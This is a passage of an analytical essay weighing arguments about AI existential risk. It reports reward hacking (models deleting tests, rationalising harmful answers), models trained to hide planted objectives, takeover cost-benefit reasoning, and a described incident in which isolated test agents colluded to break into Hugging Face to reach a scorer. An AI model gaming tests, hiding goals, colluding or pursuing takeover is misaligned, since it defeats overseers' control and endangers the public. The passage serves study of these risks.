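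I think this defence describes Grace's claim correctly, and the claim is a good reply to the boredom example. It doesn't address the sensor-hacking example, in which the proxy leaves out nothing important in 999 plans. Faces are also unusually easy to check. Anyone can see that green goo is wrong, but a bad plan for the economy could look fine to everyone who reviewed it.

### Experiments on trained models

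Sensor hacking was hypothetical in 2022, but developers now regularly see a simpler version of it, called reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines this as earning a high reward without completing the intended task. For example, a model that is supposed to fix a program might delete the tests instead, and training will reinforce the deletion just as it would a real repair.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether teaching a model good values first would prevent this. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution whose rules included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, and measured the result on separate tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Without the constitution, the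 model's cheating rate on one set of tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following it. The earlier training kept some effect, as these models gamed the scoring less often than the original model on short written tasks unlike the coding ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded answers to harmful requests, but only when the requests were rewritten as maths problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to these rewritten requests rose from 8% to 82%, while its behaviour on plainly worded requests barely changed. Jenner and Treutlein feared this pattern of good behaviour in ordinary cases and very bad behaviour in a few. The models with the constitution ended up at about the same rate, even though they had learned its rules. In 92% of their harmful answers, they first reasoned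 that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon".

Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the bad behaviour on purpose, so their results don't measure how often developers do so by accident. They do show that good values learned earlier are a weak defence when the reward is wrong. *SimHack* (2026) reports that giving a model more attempts at each task can make cheating start earlier, because a rare trick is more likely to turn up and earn a reward. This is the 1,000-plan example with training doing the search, and it can happen even if reward isn't the model's goal. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to cheat on programming tests also became more deceptive about its use of tools, while a comparison model became less so.

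Treutlein has since worked on detecting hidden goals. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective without knowing beforehand what it was.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 planted behaviours and had learned not to confess to it. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat access, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had a second AI write varied passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. On the hardest group of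 models, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%.

The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger investigators may do better. But planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training. The difficulty for Grace's argument is that $d$ can be large even when a model's everyday behaviour suggests it is small.

### Whether safe motives must be human-like

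The argument so far assumes that an AI will use its learned values to choose the best outcome it can find. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. He accepts that current techniques can't produce an AI whose long-term goals anyone should be happy to see it pursue without limit. But the AI he proposes wouldn't need such goals, and he thinks this target leaves more room for error.

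Carlsmith compares recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph with creating the most cat-like image possible. A slightly odd concept of a cat is usually good enough for the first task but may fail badly at the second. He argues that refusing to do forbidden things is more like recognising cats. Suppose an AI cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some strange cases. The AI is still safe if it never meets a case in which the difference leads to catastrophe.

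In the 1,000-plan example, this amounts to adding a filter that rejects any plan involving tampering. The filter could wrongly reject a fifth of the harmless plans and make the AI less useful without making it dangerous, provided that it caught the one bad plan. But there may be many bad plans. If 50 different ways of tampering all outscored every honest plan, and the filter had an independent 98% chance of catching each, at least one would get through about 64% of the time:

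$$1-0.98^{50}\approx0.64$$

An AI that picked the highest-scoring remaining plan would then choose a disastrous one. Carlsmith recognises this problem, which researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbour", and thinks it is worst when an AI has very many routes to power. He therefore wants developers to restrict what an AI can do as well as what it wants.

His argument partly supports Grace, because it means that an AI's values could fall well outside the human range without causing a catastrophe. He points out that nobody has shown refusal to be fragile in the way many people think value is, and that present models already behave fairly well in unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky no longer relies much on the boredom example. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that current technology is too poor to come that close to human values, and that the more likely failure is a goal that looks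 roughly right in training but has its maximum somewhere very different. Jenner and Treutlein hold a similar view.

Carlsmith's optimism applies mainly to AI systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help researchers find better methods. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on systems smarter than people to refuse power when the systems' motives are strange and poorly understood.

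## Whether AI systems could overpower humanity

An AI system with bad goals can ruin the future only if it can overpower people. The basic case assumes that superhuman systems could do so, and Grace wrote more counterarguments to this premise than to any other.

Introductions to AI risk often argue that people dominate other species because they are more intelligent, so anything still more intelligent would dominate people. Grace thinks human power comes mostly from knowledge and institutions that people share and build up over generations. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She concludes that a system somewhat smarter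 than one person is unlikely to invent better weapons than a whole society can. By default, she expects its owners to sell its work like anyone else's and keep the money. She concedes that AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

People will also have their own AI tools. In Grace's example, an AI agent that made art would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. A small gap between AI agents and people with AI tools would make any loss of control slower and easier to counter, for instance by subsidising human involvement. Employers might also avoid AI agents because nobody can verify the agents' values.

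Finally, Grace argues that taking over the universe would take a great deal of effort. She gives the example of wanting good romance. Controlling the universe would help with that, but it would take so much effort that she never considers it. A takeover would presumably be easier for an AI, but she asks whether it would be so much easier that a plan that is laughable for almost any human goal would become obviously the best one.

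### A threshold that can move

Jenner and Treutlein answer these points together. They think most concern AI that is only slightly more capable than a person, and that developers will keep building more capable systems until one can overpower humanity. The outcome then depends on whether people can first reach a state that is safe from AI. They suspect that taking over the world is easier than making sure no other AI ever does.

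This is a good answer to the example of Alice and Bob. If AI systems together do as much thinking as a whole society, a lone genius is no longer a relevant comparison. Grace herself says that systems with the combined ability of a million present-day civilisations could probably take over.

The argument that AI capability will keep rising is a weaker answer to Grace's point about tools, because the capability needed to overpower humanity can rise too. If AI capability starts at 1 and doubles every year, and a takeover requires 100, AI passes that level after seven years. If better defences raise the requirement by half each year, it takes 17 years, and if they double it each year, AI never gets there. Rising AI capability alone doesn't show which of these cases is realistic.

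The reply also leaves the cost of takeover mostly unanswered, since a system that could take over might still do better by working normally. Let a successful takeover be worth 1 to the system, a failed one 0, and ordinary work $w$. If the chance of success is $p$, an attempt is worthwhile only when

$$p>w$$

An AI system that can get 95% of what it wants by ordinary work needs a better than 95% chance of winning for a takeover attempt to be worthwhile. More capability raises its chance of winning, but may also raise the share it can get by ordinary work. For a goal that could always use more resources, that share may stay close to zero, so this objection depends heavily on what AI systems end up wanting.

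### Headroom and short-term goals

Grace also asks how much room there is to improve on human performance, which she calls headroom. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, forks can hardly be improved, and chaos limits how well anyone can forecast the weather. She still guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but the gains may cancel out in contests, such as when excellent AI prosecutors face excellent AI defence lawyers.

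Jenner and Treutlein reply that the argument doesn't need AI to have headroom, or room to outperform humans, in every task. They say some valuable tasks have plenty, which gives firms a reason to build very capable systems. They also say there is a lot of headroom in taking over the world, meaning that AI will be better at this than people are at preventing it. They expect most readers to agree and don't argue for it. The first claim is easy to accept, but the second assumes that defences can't keep up, which is the point in dispute.

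Grace also objects that seizing power makes sense only for a system with long-term goals. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess. People rarely have goals for a hundred years ahead, so firms may have little reason to train AI to have them. Jenner and Treutlein think people do have such goals and would build AI to pursue them, but their main answer is that goals spanning a few years are enough. If an AI could take over within a year (they think it would need less time), doing so could be the most natural way to achieve a goal for the next few years.

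Suppose an AI wants to produce as much as possible over five years and would normally produce one unit a year. If it spends the first year on a takeover and then produces two units a year, it produces eight units instead of five. But if a failed attempt leaves it with nothing, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 62.5%. If the takeover took four years, the AI would produce only two units even if success were certain. The reply is right that an AI doesn't need distant goals to have a reason to take over, provided takeover is quick and likely to work.

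### The comparison with corporations

Grace's last counterargument restates the basic case with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from humanity's, and they can do things no individual can. They cause real problems, yet few people consider them an existential threat. Someone might answer that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in, or that corporations aren't smart or coherent enough. Grace says the argument about AI then has to include these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

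Jenner and Treutlein answer that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Each has relatively few people, who only partly share its aims and have difficulty coordinating. They think an extremely well-coordinated corporation could be dangerous. They also think economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long term, but that this would happen much more slowly than AI is improving.

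This partly meets Grace's demand, because their version of the argument relies on capability continuing to grow, and a corporation's capability can't grow in the same way. But it also means they must claim that AI systems won't have the same trouble working together. One commenter on the reply suggested that the two dangers might combine, with AI "supercharging" corporations that already pursue the wrong objectives.

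Grace discussed the objection again in her interview with van der Merwe and Stafforini, who asked about her essay, not the reply. She said people are already "surrounded by superhuman misaligned agents" without especially bad results, so what matters is how powerful the new ones are. She found it plausible that AI would produce agents powerful enough to be an existential risk. She gave an overall estimate of 7%, but also wanted numbers for almost every part of the argument. One could estimate how much new cognitive labour there will be, what share of it will pursue goals, and what share of that will pursue goals people would prefer to avoid.

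If half of AI labour pursued goals, and 2% of that half pursued unwelcome ones, then 1% of all AI labour would pursue unwelcome goals. This might be manageable if AI did as much thinking as humanity does, but if AI did a hundred times as much, that 1% alone would equal all human thinking.

### Working within the economy

A commenter on the reply thought Grace's most compelling point about power was that an AI system might serve its own interests best by working within society. A sufficiently capable system could take over the world of 2022, but by the time one exists, people will have more experience of controlling AI and may have other AI systems to help them. As long as people own most of the property, an AI might get more of what it wants by earning it. The commenter thought the crux was whether AI systems would collude by default. They might, especially if they were copies of each other,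 but coordination is difficult, and harder still in secret.

The commenter compared AI systems with soldiers. A soldier with a sword was only slightly more dangerous than a civilian, but guns and missiles have since made each soldier far more powerful. By the reply's reasoning, one soldier should eventually be able to conquer the world. The idea has some basis, since the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a modern force could presumably do it with fewer. Yet no single soldier today could take over even a small city. A coup requires many soldiers, who must each trust people who are already breaking their promises to someone else.

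The Inca example also supports the other side, because it shows what can happen when only the attacker has the better weapons. The analogy with a coup depends on the plotters making up their minds separately. Suppose a plot needs 500 participants, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is

$$0.99^{500}\approx0.7\%$$

If the participants are copies that all make the same choice, the chance could be as high as 99%. The commenter noted that this makes it unclear whether teaching AI systems to be more cooperative is good or bad for safety.

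One of the reply's two authors conceded that "our response to part C doesn't address this well", meaning their answers about power. He expected collusion to become likely at some point but wasn't sure it was the most important crux. He thought that whether AI could keep other AI in check depended largely on methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He didn't think anyone yet knew how to make these methods work well enough.

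In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best available evidence on how readily copies of an AI model cooperate. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal model.

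The agents weren't trying to gain power over people. METR had AI analysts sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 wanted to learn how the test was scored or get access to the scorer. Twenty-one wanted to help other agents or the group. The investigators didn't check this sorting in detail. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest, showing a kind of trust that coup plotters tend to lack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but the report describes only one that refused to take part at all.

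This is strong evidence against the idea that AI systems will find it hard to cooperate without permission, but much weaker evidence about secret plots. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the short summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents still depended on OpenAI's computers, and many of them stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs.

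The case also bears on short-term goals, since the agents were trying to pass a test that lasted a few days. Even so, 66 of the 100 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or login credentials. The agents pursued resources for a narrow goal, as Jenner and Treutlein predict, though this was very far from a takeover.

### Losing control without a coup

The author who had conceded the point about power said that, for a compact argument, he would probably rely on the slow drift described in Christiano's *What failure looks like*. AI systems might stay within the economy and rarely break laws in ways anyone would notice. People would own everything on paper but find it harder and harder to get the outcomes they wanted. The systems wouldn't need to escape control or be good at conspiring.

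The commenter wasn't sure this would be worse than the present. People already deal with corporations and states that are smarter than they are, and clever marketing sometimes leads them to buy bad products, but they live far better than in the Stone Age, when they had more direct control. The commenter accepted that much potential value would be lost. On a total utilitarian view, which adds up all the welfare there will ever be, a future slightly better than 2022 and one in which everybody dies both fall far short of what the future could contain. Other ethical views treat these outcomes very differently.

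The definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so a comfortable but powerless humanity could qualify. Jenner and Treutlein could therefore be right about catastrophe even if nobody's living standards fell. Someone who mainly fears extinction would have less reason to worry about this outcome.

The author answered that living standards might not hold up either. Pursuing a proxy, such as sales, may improve people's lives at first and then damage them when AI pursues it much harder, so that the benefit follows an inverted U. For example, let $x$ be how hard AI pursues the proxy and the benefit be

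$$V(x)=10x-x^2$$

The benefit rises from 9 at $x=1$ to 25 at $x=5$, then falls to zero at $x=10$ and keeps falling, even if sales rise throughout. The author's own example was persuasion. AI might become superhumanly persuasive, but it might also filter advertisements and write honest reviews, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why the good record of corporations and states might not last. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. For over a century, around 60% of American national income has gone to labour, and those wages let people buy what they want. States depend on citizens for taxes and on human soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. If AI does the work, firms and governments lose much of their reason to look after people. They cite states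 funded by oil revenue as a partial precedent, since these states depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

This is the kind of difference Grace asked for, because today's corporations need human workers and customers. It also gives people less reason to hope that owning property will protect them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

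The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The commenter's prosperous future resembles the first. The second could follow if AI systems outbid people for land and energy. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so early prosperity would be weak evidence of later prosperity.

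*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. A slow decline should give people time to object, and they would still have votes and money when it began. Kulveit and colleagues reply that firms and states that hold back will lose out to those that don't, and that companies can use their growing wealth to influence governments. But they also think intervention is still possible. They describe plausible mechanisms without estimating how likely these are to overcome resistance, so Grace's request for numbers applies to their argument as well.

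### Slow takeoff and permanent safety

How much time people would have depends on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Grace doubts that it will be very fast. Feedback loops can be slow, and technology has been helping to improve technology for a long time without an explosion. The author thought a fast takeoff would make it very unlikely that AI systems stayed within human institutions, so its probability limits how much comfort that hope can give:

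$$P(\text{AI keeps working within society})\lesssim 1-P(\text{fast takeoff})$$

If a fast takeoff has a probability of 0.3, the hope covers at most about 0.7 of the possibilities. He acknowledged that nobody has a conclusive argument that the probability is close to 1. The commenter was fairly sceptical of a takeoff in under six months, but worried that society might adapt too slowly even with years of clear warning.

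In a separate exchange, another commenter said that Jenner and Treutlein had answered the wrong claim. They took Grace to be arguing that things will be fine if AI never becomes dangerously capable, but the commenter thought her essay made a good case that things will be fine if takeoff is slow. One of the two replied that he hadn't read her that way. He agreed that she gives reasons to expect a slow takeoff but saw no argument that this would be enough. Most of his reasons for expecting trial and error to fail, such as deceptive systems and misleading measurements, would still apply. Extra years help much less if people can't see what is going wrong. The commenter also called safety a common good, which suggests that each developer may invest too little in it however much time there is.

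The same commenter objected to Jenner and Treutlein's assumption that humanity needs to reach a permanently safe state. The risk only has to fall quickly enough. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% this year and halves every year, the total over all future years is about

$$1\%+0.5\%+0.25\%+\dots=2\%$$

The exact figure is slightly lower, because a catastrophe can happen only once. Every year carries some risk, but humanity has a 98% chance of surviving them all. If the risk stayed at 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 63% within a century and would approach certainty over a long enough period.

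The author agreed and called this a weakness of the reply. He suspected that most of the arguments could still hold in a more general form, but he hadn't found a version he liked. Such a version would have to show that the yearly risk will stay high or fall too slowly, which depends on whether defences can improve as fast as AI does.
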